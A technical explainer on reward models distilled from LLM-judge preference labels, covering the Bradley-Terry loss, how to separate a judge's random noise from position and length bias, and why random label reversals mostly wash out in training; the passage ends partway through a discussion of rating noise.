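# Which LLM judge errors a distilled reward model inherits and which it washes out

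## What is a reward model distilled from an LLM judge, and what counts as a judge error?

A reward model is a model trained to read a prompt and a response and return one number for how good the response is. To train a chatbot, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the original version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices.

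Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many teams instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses or to score a single response. A distilled reward model is a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts. The name comes from distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The judge's mistakes go into the training data along with its good verdicts, but only some of them noticeably affect the student's scores.

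### From prompts to scores

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) distilled a reward model from an LLM judge. They showed PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, pairs of candidate summaries of Reddit posts and asked it to write out its reasoning, then name the better summary, "1" or "2". They used the probabilities it gave to those two answers as the label, so a label could be 0.6 against 0.4 instead of simply naming a winner. They ran every pair twice, with the summaries in opposite order, and averaged the results. Then they trained a much smaller model on the labels and used its scores as the reward in training a summariser. Human raters preferred the trained summariser to its starting point 71% of the time, against 73% for one trained the same way on human labels.

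The basic unit is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which is better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs. In the first stage, a group of strong language models labelled pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt and the order of the responses randomised, while people labelled a separate set for checking the reward model. The second stage extended the curation to tens of millions of pairs with no further human work. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling preferences from language models as standard practice. Its simple baseline is to collect answers from several different models, draw two at random, and ask the teacher model which is better.

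The finished reward model is mainly used to supply the reward in reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several complete answers (best-of-N sampling), as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Fitting the scores to the labels takes one formula. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

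$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, where $y_w$ is the response marked better and $y_l$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the prompt asks how to get the last element of a list in Python. One response correctly recommends `L[-1]`, and the other recommends `L[0]`, which returns the first element. Suppose the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives `L[-1]` a probability of about 0.69 of winning. If the judge chose `L[-1]`, the loss is 0.37, and the next update widens the gap a little. If the judge wrongly chose `L[0]`, the loss is 1.17, and the update narrows the gap. The wrong label also changes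 the gap more, since the slope of the loss is 0.69 in that case and 0.31 in the other. A single wrong label can therefore do harm, but whether it does depends on how the other pairs in the dataset change the same scores.

With soft labels like those of Lee and colleagues, the loss becomes a weighted average of the two cases. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 pulls the gap towards 0.41, where the formula gives 0.6.

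The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference unchanged. We therefore can't tell which answer is better from a score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.9 on another.

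### Two responses at once, or one at a time

A pairwise judge gets both responses in a single prompt and can write several paragraphs of reasoning before its verdict. The student reward model usually gets one response at a time and outputs only a number, which a small added layer computes from the model's internal state at the last token. If the judge's verdict depends on comparing the two responses, the student has to reproduce it from properties of each response taken separately.

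Even a single model can judge the same pair differently in the two formats. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs, both side by side and one response at a time. In the side-by-side comparisons, the models regularly picked a winner between responses whose separate scores from the same model differed by a fraction of a point out of ten.

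Some reward models are pairwise. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes a pairwise model and a single-response model, both trained on human preferences. The team used the single-response model to guide reinforcement learning and both models to compare candidate chatbots. Below, "reward model" means the single-response type unless stated otherwise.

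### Why teams distil

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Newer judges cost more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared fifteen of them, and the most expensive, GPT-6 Astra, cost 12.18 dollars per thousand verdicts and took a median of 1.9 seconds for each. The paper's evaluator, JEV, cost about 4 cents per thousand verdicts and took 0.15 seconds for each.

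At about a cent per verdict, an LLM judge becomes expensive during training. If the chatbot writes 16 answers to each prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts, or about 1.46 dollars per prompt at the GPT-6 Astra price, while a reward model needs only 16 quick scores. NVIDIA's developers had this problem with their own judge, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes cutting the comparisons so that their number grows linearly with the number of answers rather than quadratically.

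*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a small scorer with a larger judge inside a training run. The scorer was built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained on 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled against rubrics. The labels cost about $2.43. The larger judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that generated its judgements as text. Judging took 2.3 hours with the scorer and 25 with the larger judge, and the model trained on the scorer's ratings scored higher on a science benchmark (0.643 against 0.594). The whole run sped up by a smaller factor than judging did, because judging calls run in parallel and the rest of training takes as long as before. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar difference for a scorer that rates single steps of a task, which took about 0.3 seconds per item, compared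 with 7 to 10 for Claude Sonnet 5 as judge.

The other advantage of a reward model is that it gives each response a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular. Pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and someone then has to decide how to turn them into rewards.

Teams lose the judge's ability to reason about each case when they replace it with a reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in content despite differences in style, Xu and colleagues report 46.6% for a leading reward model of the time, which is worse than chance, and 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as judge. But reward models sometimes score higher than LLM judges. One of the 8-billion-parameter reward models of Liu and colleagues averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge.

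A distilled reward model also goes stale as the chatbot trains, because the chatbot's answers drift away from the ones the reward model learned on. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model and had the judge score each answer directly, which worked at least as well in their tests.

Some large developers also use LLM judges directly in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for its V4 series and has the model being trained grade answers itself, against rubrics. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes every pair of answers to a prompt, reasons about the two, then scores and ranks them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the strongest judges, which repeatedly write long critiques, account for a large share of the cost of each training step. Distillation remains common, and *Codifying the Judge* (2026) gives a typical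 small example, a 3-billion-parameter model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss to 20,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

### Wrong compared with what?

A verdict is an error if it disagrees with the reference label, the label treated as correct. For the Python question, that label is easy to get by running the code. Most prompts have no such check, so researchers use human labels instead. Lee and colleagues, for example, converted each soft label into a single choice and counted how often it matched the human choice.

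Human choices are an unreliable standard. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident but wrong answer. The French government runs a public site where people vote between chatbot answers, and its report, *compar:IA* (2026), acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully, or may choose by length, tone or formatting.

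Careless voting lowers a judge's measured accuracy, while a bias that voters share with the judge can raise it. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of pairs, and the human labels are wrong on 10% of them, independently of the judge. The two then agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of pairs, so the judge looks worse than it is. Even a flawless judge would score only 90%. Now suppose people and the judge both favor long answers too much. When this leads both to choose the worse answer, the judge is marked correct.

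Nobody can fully separate human bias from human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a popular preference dataset. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time, perhaps because lists are easier to use. The researchers also built pairs that differed mainly in one feature and used the majority of three human votes as the reference. Reward models differed from the human majority in only about 15% of the formatting pairs, but in more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. By that standard, a preference for lists is barely an error. A stricter reference, such as whether readers learned more, could give a different result.

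As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data as the reverse. Most of the evidence below fits his description of synthetic data, but calling human data low-bias seems generous, given how the voters on the French site may behave. Liu and colleagues sensibly required their human annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed before deciding. This makes their labels a better reference for facts and code, but does little for questions of taste.

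### Three ways for a judge to be wrong

Some verdicts have run-to-run noise, meaning they change when the judge gets the same question again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs ten times each, with identical inputs and the sampling temperature at zero, which should remove most of the randomness. The verdict still varied on ten of the pairs.

Other mistakes are stable but specific to one item. For example, a judge's training data may have given the wrong year for when a small town got its railway station. The judge will then prefer the wrong answer to a question about that year every time, so taking the majority of ten judgments does not help. But the student learns nothing from this mistake that it could apply to an unrelated question, such as one about tax law.

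Other mistakes recur whenever a response has a particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues give a pair of answers on the benefits of exercise. One says in one plain sentence that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The other pads out much the same points with phrases like "muscular fortification". A judge has a systematic bias if it prefers the padded answer here and also prefers padded answers to questions about cooking and contract law. Length is easy to detect in any response, so the student can learn to reward length as though it were quality.

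Run-to-run noise and the railway mistake are both idiosyncratic errors, meaning wrong verdicts on single examples that the student cannot predict from the text. These errors tend to cancel over many pairs, unlike systematic errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "idiosyncratic" differently in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The "idiosyncratic biases" in its subtitle concern length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, which are typical of text written by language models. This report classes all of these biases as systematic.

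Whether a judge error acts as bias or noise depends on the student as much as on the judge. Dating one railway opening ten years too early is an isolated mistake, but if the judge did this on several hundred such questions in the training set, the student could learn to prefer early dates. Conversely, a judge may consistently favour whichever response comes first. A student that scores one response at a time gets no information about the order, so if the pipeline shuffled the order at random, the resulting errors are effectively random for the student. The student's capacity may matter too. An 8-billion-parameter student might be able to detect circular arguments when a 0.6-billion-parameter one cannot, in which case the same labels would carry a bias for the larger model and only noise for the smaller.

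## How can idiosyncratic errors be told apart from systematic bias in a judge's labels?

Researchers can't tell the cause of an error from a single wrong verdict, so they have to query the judge again or look for a pattern across many wrong verdicts. The easiest but least informative test is to repeat the same question. They can also swap the order of the two responses, edit one feature of a response without changing its content, or check whether the text of new pairs predicts how the judge's labels will differ from the reference labels.

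### Repeating the question

To measure run-to-run noise, Yagubyan used the 29 closely matched pairs described earlier, which cover ten kinds of task, from coding to ethics. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the same model's majority verdict for that pair. The rate was lower for most pairs (the medians were 4% and 6%), but for each model it exceeded 20% on eight of the 29. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

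Yagubyan also drew random subsets of the 50 verdicts to see how many votes it takes to match the 50-vote majority. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time. Averaged over all pairs, it took 3 votes to reach 90% agreement with the majority and 11 to reach 95%. The average isn't much use for planning, because the 14 steadiest pairs needed only 3 votes to reach 95% and the other 15 needed more than 50.

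These figures mix noise with position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses from trial to trial. If a judge always picked the first response, its verdicts would differ between two trials half the time, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* avoids this problem in its main experiment by keeping the order fixed. At temperature zero, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

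That paper also separates how many pairs get different verdicts across runs from how often the verdicts on those pairs differ. In the 50-pair trial described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied on ten pairs. Two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time on those ten, or 6.4% of the time across all 50. These rates are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If the verdicts on a pair split 80 to 20, Yagubyan counts 20%, while the chance that two runs disagree is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$.

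More votes bring us closer to the judge's settled opinion, but they can't expose a stable mistake like the wrong railway date.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that even a very bad judge can agree with itself almost all the time. They sampled each judge several times per pair and measured how strongly its errors correlated across samples. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for judges from the Qwen3 family, where 1 would mean that a judge that gets a pair wrong once gets it wrong every time. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of pairs. At that accuracy, correlations in this range imply that two samples disagree on only about 1 to 3% of pairs. Taking the majority of five samples raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to only 48.2%.

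*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, supports the same conclusion. Scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge. Most of the disagreement was therefore stable, and rerunning a single judge would not have revealed it.

Rewording the judge's instructions makes the test tougher. When Yagubyan reworded them for ten of the pairs, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that agreement across repeated samples measures only the randomness of text generation, and that claims about the judge itself need either varied wording or reference labels. A judge that gets a railway date wrong will probably still get it wrong when the instructions are reworded.

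### Swapping the order

If a judge reliably changes its pick when the two responses swap places, the cause is position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test alongside the repeat test, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks, all at temperature zero. To measure consistency, they had each judge evaluate every pair three to five times. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. Every response appears once in each place, so a judge that ignores order scores zero.

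Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, and a position bias of 0.192, so one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always picked the first response would have perfect repeat reliability and the largest possible position bias, so calling this combination a paradox, as Norman and colleagues do, seems too strong. But developers who check only whether verdicts repeat would rate Qwen 3 8B as their best judge. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels was the third lowest of the 21 judges.

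The result of a swap test also depends on which pairs are used. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench. The median across judges rose from about 9% to 17%. A swap test on easy pairs can therefore understate how often a judge's verdicts will change on the close pairs in a training set.

Swapping tells us nothing about biases that follow the response. A judge that favours the longer answer will favour it in either place.

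### Editing one feature

Researchers test for a bias like this with counterfactual pairs, which differ in one feature but have the same content. Yang and colleagues added a fixed stretch of harmless padding to responses in LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons. Sensitivity to the padding was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts.

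Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the answer order was reversed (correlation −0.957). This correlation comes from a single dataset. Qwen3-1.7B, at the low end of accuracy, did no better than guessing on these pairs, and answer order can easily change the verdict of a judge with no real preference. The stronger judges' remaining sensitivity to order is more informative, because they usually identified the better answer.

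Norman and colleagues measured length bias in unedited answers as the correlation between the length difference and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They rightly warn against concluding that the bias has gone. In natural pairs, the longer answer may also be more thorough or more rambling, and the correlation combines these effects with the effect of length. Padding an answer comes closer to changing only its length.

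The choice of which response to edit also matters. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran tests from an existing benchmark, CALM, which pads only the worse response. A judge that penalizes padding passes such a test easily and even gains accuracy, so they also padded the better response. All five of their 2026 LLM judges penalized padding enough to count as biased, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

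An edit can easily change more than intended. In one of the CALM tests, a language model rewrites a response in an emotional tone. Lukassen and colleagues also ran these tests on typed decision models such as JEV, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But one of the angry rewrites, an answer to a sum about car prices, includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a tutoring answer that rude would deserve a lower mark. The researchers note that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so only some of the drop is clearly bias.

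A change of verdict after an edit doesn't show whether the original verdict was right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the edit, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

Even random edits can push verdicts in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos and other surface noise to text that LLM judges were checking for social stereotypes. The noise turned neutral verdicts into "biased" ones up to 120 times as often as the reverse.

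### Correcting for random flips

A judge that changes its mind at random will also change some verdicts after a swap or an edit. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, worked out a correction. Let $x$ be the share of pairs on which the judge's settled verdict matches the human choice, and $q$ the chance that a given run flips the verdict. The match rate that we observe is

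$$p = x(1-q) + (1-x)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{p-q}{1-2q}.$$

Wei and colleagues define position bias as the judge's match rate when the human-preferred response comes first, minus its match rate when that response comes second. They estimated $q$, the probability that a label flips at random, separately for each order by asking the judge five times, and corrected both match rates before subtracting. Suppose the observed rates are 80% and 70%, and $q$ is 5% in both orders. The corrected rates are 83.3% and 72.2%, so random flipping had reduced the measured bias from 11.1 points to 10.

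Unequal flip rates can also create a bias between orders when the settled verdicts have none. If the settled match rate is 80% in both orders, but the judge flips 3% of verdicts in one order and 10% in the other, the observed match rates are 78.2% and 74%.

The correction was usually small for the judges in the study. GPT-4o at temperature 0.1 repeated its verdict about 96 to 97% of the time, which makes the corrected bias 6 to 9% larger than the raw bias. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally likely to flip its verdict on any pair in a group, which Yagubyan's results contradict. If the judge flips mostly on close pairs, where its settled verdict is right only about half the time, the flips mostly cancel out and the corrected match rates are too high.

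Lukassen and colleagues use a simpler measure that needs no such assumption. They send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the swap or edit. They call the difference the excess. It can slightly understate a bias, because a random flip sometimes undoes the effect of an edit, but noise doesn't inflate it. The typical decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests by raw changes, but in only three by excess.

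The position excess was at most 6 verdicts per 100 for the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two 2024 judges. Yang and colleagues' higher figures of 11.7 to 14.7% for the MiniMax models are not directly comparable, because they did not subtract repetitions and they used adversarial pairs.

Any correction also depends on measuring the judge's error rates on the kind of outputs whose labels are being corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that when two models are compared by their judged performance, applying one shared correction to both can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence, if the judge errs differently on each.

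### Predicting the judge's mistakes

Researchers can only edit features that they already suspect. For a more general test, they can use reference labels to record which response the judge overrated in each pair. They then fit a predictor to the text of some pairs and test it on pairs with different prompts. If it predicts the direction of the judge's errors on the new pairs, the errors contain a systematic bias.

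To identify systematic bias, a predictor has to predict which kind of response the judge's errors favour. It might learn that the judge often errs on long maths problems, but if those errors favour each kind of response equally often, they only make the student's maths labels noisier.

With a single feature, this test just compares two groups. Wei and colleagues measured length bias as how often the judge agreed with people who preferred the longer response, minus how often it agreed with people who didn't. The difference was positive for every judge they tested, and about 20 points for their most accurate judge of summaries.

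*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) examined 47 features of responses, from word count to creativity, as possible sources of disagreement between people and LLM judges. People gave creative and engaging responses more credit than the judges did. On technical questions, the differences were not statistically significant.

Other work searches for features that nobody has listed. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to discover new biases automatically. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on an identifiable group of pairs. For example, a judge that favours its own model family is overconfident about answers from that family. The method reduces miscalibration over many groups at once, including groups the researchers did not specify.

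A judge with a low error rate can still be systematically biased. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against lists of ten points each. It was wrong on only 4.72% of points, but nearly all its errors were lenient. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. This leniency favours whichever answer leaves out more. Zhu could detect it only because the dataset included correct labels for every point. On the same data, a standard reliability statistic that needs no correct labels was 0.52 for both the judge's labels and the correct ones, so it did not reveal the bias.

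For distillation, the best predictor is probably a model of the same size and type as the planned student. If it can't predict the errors from the text, the student is unlikely to learn them either. A bigger model might find patterns the student can't learn, and a predictor that uses only a short list of features might miss patterns the student would learn. The test also misses any bias the judge shares with the people who wrote the reference labels.

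### Splitting a 25% error rate

Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs with reliable reference labels. It asks the judge about each pair many times in both orders. The training labels will come from a single verdict per pair, with the order chosen at random. The results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Repeated in the same order | After swapping | Against the reference | Pairs | Expected wrong labels |
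|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time | Same winner | Right | 640 | 0 |
| Same verdict every time | Same winner | Wrong | 140 | 140 |
| Same verdict every time | The other response wins | Right in one order only | 120 | 60 |
| Varies, about half and half | Varies too | Right about half the time | 100 | 50 |
| **Total** | | | **1,000** | **250** |

The 100 wavering pairs produce 50 wrong labels, so run-to-run noise accounts for 5 of the 25 percentage points of error. Two runs with the responses in the same order disagree on about half of these pairs and on no others, so the judge agrees with itself 95% of the time but is right 75% of the time.

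Swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict on all 120 order-dependent pairs and about half of the wavering ones, 170 in total, or 17%. Subtracting the 5% that change on repetition alone leaves 12%. Position bias causes an error on half of these pairs, or 6 percentage points of error.

The other 14 points are stable errors that survive both repetition and swapping. To look for a length bias, the team splits the 780 pairs with a steady winner by whether the better response is longer or shorter. Suppose there are 390 of each. The judge is wrong on 30 pairs where the better response is longer and on 110 where it is shorter. If length made no difference and the two groups were otherwise alike, these numbers would be about equal. If 30 errors per group is the normal level, length accounts for 80 errors, or 8 points, and the other 60 errors remain unexplained.

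The 80 is an upper estimate. A preference for length also corrects some verdicts when the better response is longer, so without the bias that group would have more than 30 errors. The team could get a better figure by trimming the longer response in the 110 pairs and counting how many verdicts become correct.

| Source of wrong labels | Points of the 25 | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | 5 | Repeating the question |
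| Position bias | 6 | Swapping the order |
| Length bias | up to 8 | Comparing errors by length, or trimming |
| Unexplained | 6 or more | Reference labels |

Because the order was random, the position errors are only noise to a student that scores one response at a time. Only the length errors have a known pattern that the student could learn.

The unexplained errors may be idiosyncratic, like the railway date, or they may follow a pattern that nobody has tested. Sixty errors are too few to tell which. For example, 36 of the 60 might favour the response with more headings. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The same proportion among 600 errors would almost certainly reflect a real bias.

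## Why do errors without a pattern wash out, and how many can training absorb?

Random label reversals make the better response win less often, but it still wins more often than it loses as long as the noise rate is below one half. A reward model that sees enough similar pairs will therefore usually rank responses correctly, with smaller gaps between the scores. In most experiments, a noise rate of 10 to 20% lowers accuracy by a few points at most, and the drop becomes serious somewhere above 30%. Errors average out less well when they fall mainly on close pairs, when training repeats the same data, or when a topic has few pairs.

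### How random reversals change the scores

Suppose the training set contains many pairs like the Python question, where one response has working code and the other has a simple mistake. A judge with a noise rate of $e = 0.3$ picks the working code in 70% of them. Nothing in the data distinguishes the 30% that are wrong, so the student fits the labels best by giving the working code a 70% chance of winning every time. This makes it underconfident, but it still scores the working code higher in every pair.

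More generally, let $p$ be the probability that a response wins when the labels are clean. With noise, it wins if the clean label favours it and survives, or if the clean label favours the other response and the noise reverses it:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The noise multiplies every preference's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, $1-2e$, so no preference crosses 0.5 while the noise rate $e$ is below one half. For example, a preference of 0.8 becomes 0.68 at a noise rate of 20%. At $e = 0.5$, every preference becomes 0.5 and the labels contain no information.

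Noise also limits the gap between two scores. If every label correctly favors the better response, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. With a noise rate of $e$, the best gap is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 0.85 when 30% of labels are wrong. At a gap of 0.8, the slopes given earlier are 0.31 for a correct label and 0.69 for a wrong one. The average push to widen the gap is therefore $0.7 \times 0.31 = 0.217$, and the average push to narrow it is $0.3 \times 0.69 = 0.207$. The two become equal at a gap of 0.85.

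Random errors also increase the amount of data the student needs. Suppose responses that cite a source win 60% of comparisons under clean labels. If each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, the average over $n$ pairs is about 0.2, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A noise rate of $e$ barely changes the standard error but multiplies the average by $1-2e$, so the student needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to detect the preference equally well. Getting the average two standard errors above zero takes 96 pairs with clean labels and 621 at a noise rate of 30%.

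| Noise rate | Preference strength left ($1-2e$) | Largest fitted gap | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The multiplier is larger for stronger preferences, but those need few pairs without noise. By the same standard, a response type that wins 80% of clean comparisons needs 7 pairs without noise and 65 at a noise rate of 30%.

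*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the same factor $1-2e$ in a noise-corrected loss, puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. In that range, the formula implies that training needs 1.2 to 2.8 times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels, which is affordable when a label costs a cent.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped and that the student has enough similar pairs to average over. It also assumes that a single score per response can reproduce the noisy probabilities, which is not always possible.

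For example, suppose four answers to one prompt have true scores of A = 4, B = 3.5, C = 2 and D = 0, and the training pairs compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C. Clean labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model would recover all four scores. At a noise rate of 30%, the fitted gaps are 0.81 for A over D, 0.63 for C over D and 0.52 for B over C. The last two gaps put B 1.15 above D, so B outranks A even though A is better. This happens because noise compresses large gaps more than small ones, so a chain of small gaps can add up to more than one large gap.

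Such a reversal can't happen if every answer is compared with every other answer equally often, because the better answer still wins a larger share of its comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this fact in a proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They score each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and show that even with noisy labels, the top-scoring response becomes practically as good as the best one as the number of comparisons grows. Real preference datasets are much less balanced and often have only two responses per prompt, so the student has to connect prompts through features that their responses share. Some reversals like the one between A and B are probably unavoidable.

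### What happens when researchers reverse labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. These models reached between 78.9% and 95.4% of the accuracy of models trained on the original labels. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from language models, the figure was at least 93.3%.

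The percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model with a clean accuracy of 65% would keep 77% of it by guessing. The lowest figure, for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's human-labelled HH-RLHF dataset, could therefore mean that the model learned almost nothing.

The formula seems to underestimate these losses. At a noise rate of 30%, a dataset should be worth about a sixth of its size. Shen and colleagues found that 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, so the reversals should have lowered accuracy by roughly 5%. They lowered it by between 7% and 21%, perhaps because the students memorised some of the wrong labels.

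The models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased, as the derivation predicts. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, this improved their calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels reversed. That mostly means the original models were overconfident. Better calibration doesn't show that a model is more useful, since a model that always answers 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which response is better.

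*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how little of this loss appears in accuracy. Wu reversed up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models for one pass over the data. In the 86-million-parameter model, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points, but the average score gap halved at a noise rate of about 16%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gap halved at about 33%. By the formula, the gap should halve at 25% for very close pairs and at about 15% for pairs with a clean gap of 3. The larger model's gap shrank more slowly than that, perhaps because one pass was too short for its scores to reach their best-fitting values.

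Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The improvement over a random pick was 0.335 for clean labels and practically zero at a noise rate of 50%. But every reward model's scores for its own picks rose as the number of candidates grew, even when the model was trained on pure noise, so a team that watches only those scores would not notice that the improvement had disappeared.

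Noise also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random errors can therefore strengthen an existing bias, probably because the evidence about quality gets weaker while the model's initial lean towards length stays. *PaTaRM* (2025), by contrast, reports that its own rubric-based reward model reached a higher peak with 10 to 20% of labels reversed than with none, and suggests that mild noise disrupts superficial patterns. Wu's length result makes me doubt that this holds for ordinary reward models. The standard Bradley-Terry model in the *PaTaRM* tests fell to chance at 50% noise, as expected.

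Aouad and colleagues tested much larger numbers of pairs per prompt. They drew up to 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so 33.6% of the labels contradicted that model's own ranking. Students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters then trained on the labels in one pass. With and without noise, the best quality the students could achieve by selecting answers grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs.

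Such slow growth helps to explain why large datasets tolerate noise. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, cutting a dataset to a sixth of its size would lower the gain by about 15% if it started with 600 pairs, but by only about 7% if it started with 300,000. But this was also the least harmful kind of noise. The reversals fell mostly on pairs with nearly equal scores, in exactly the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the student didn't have to compress its scores.

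Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, about 8,700 pairs of responses for which people had rated how much better one was, from −3 to +3. Their loss fits these ratings instead of just the winner. They replaced a growing share of the ratings, up to all of them, with random ones from the seven levels. A random rating favours either response equally often, so replacing half of the ratings is like reversing a quarter of them.

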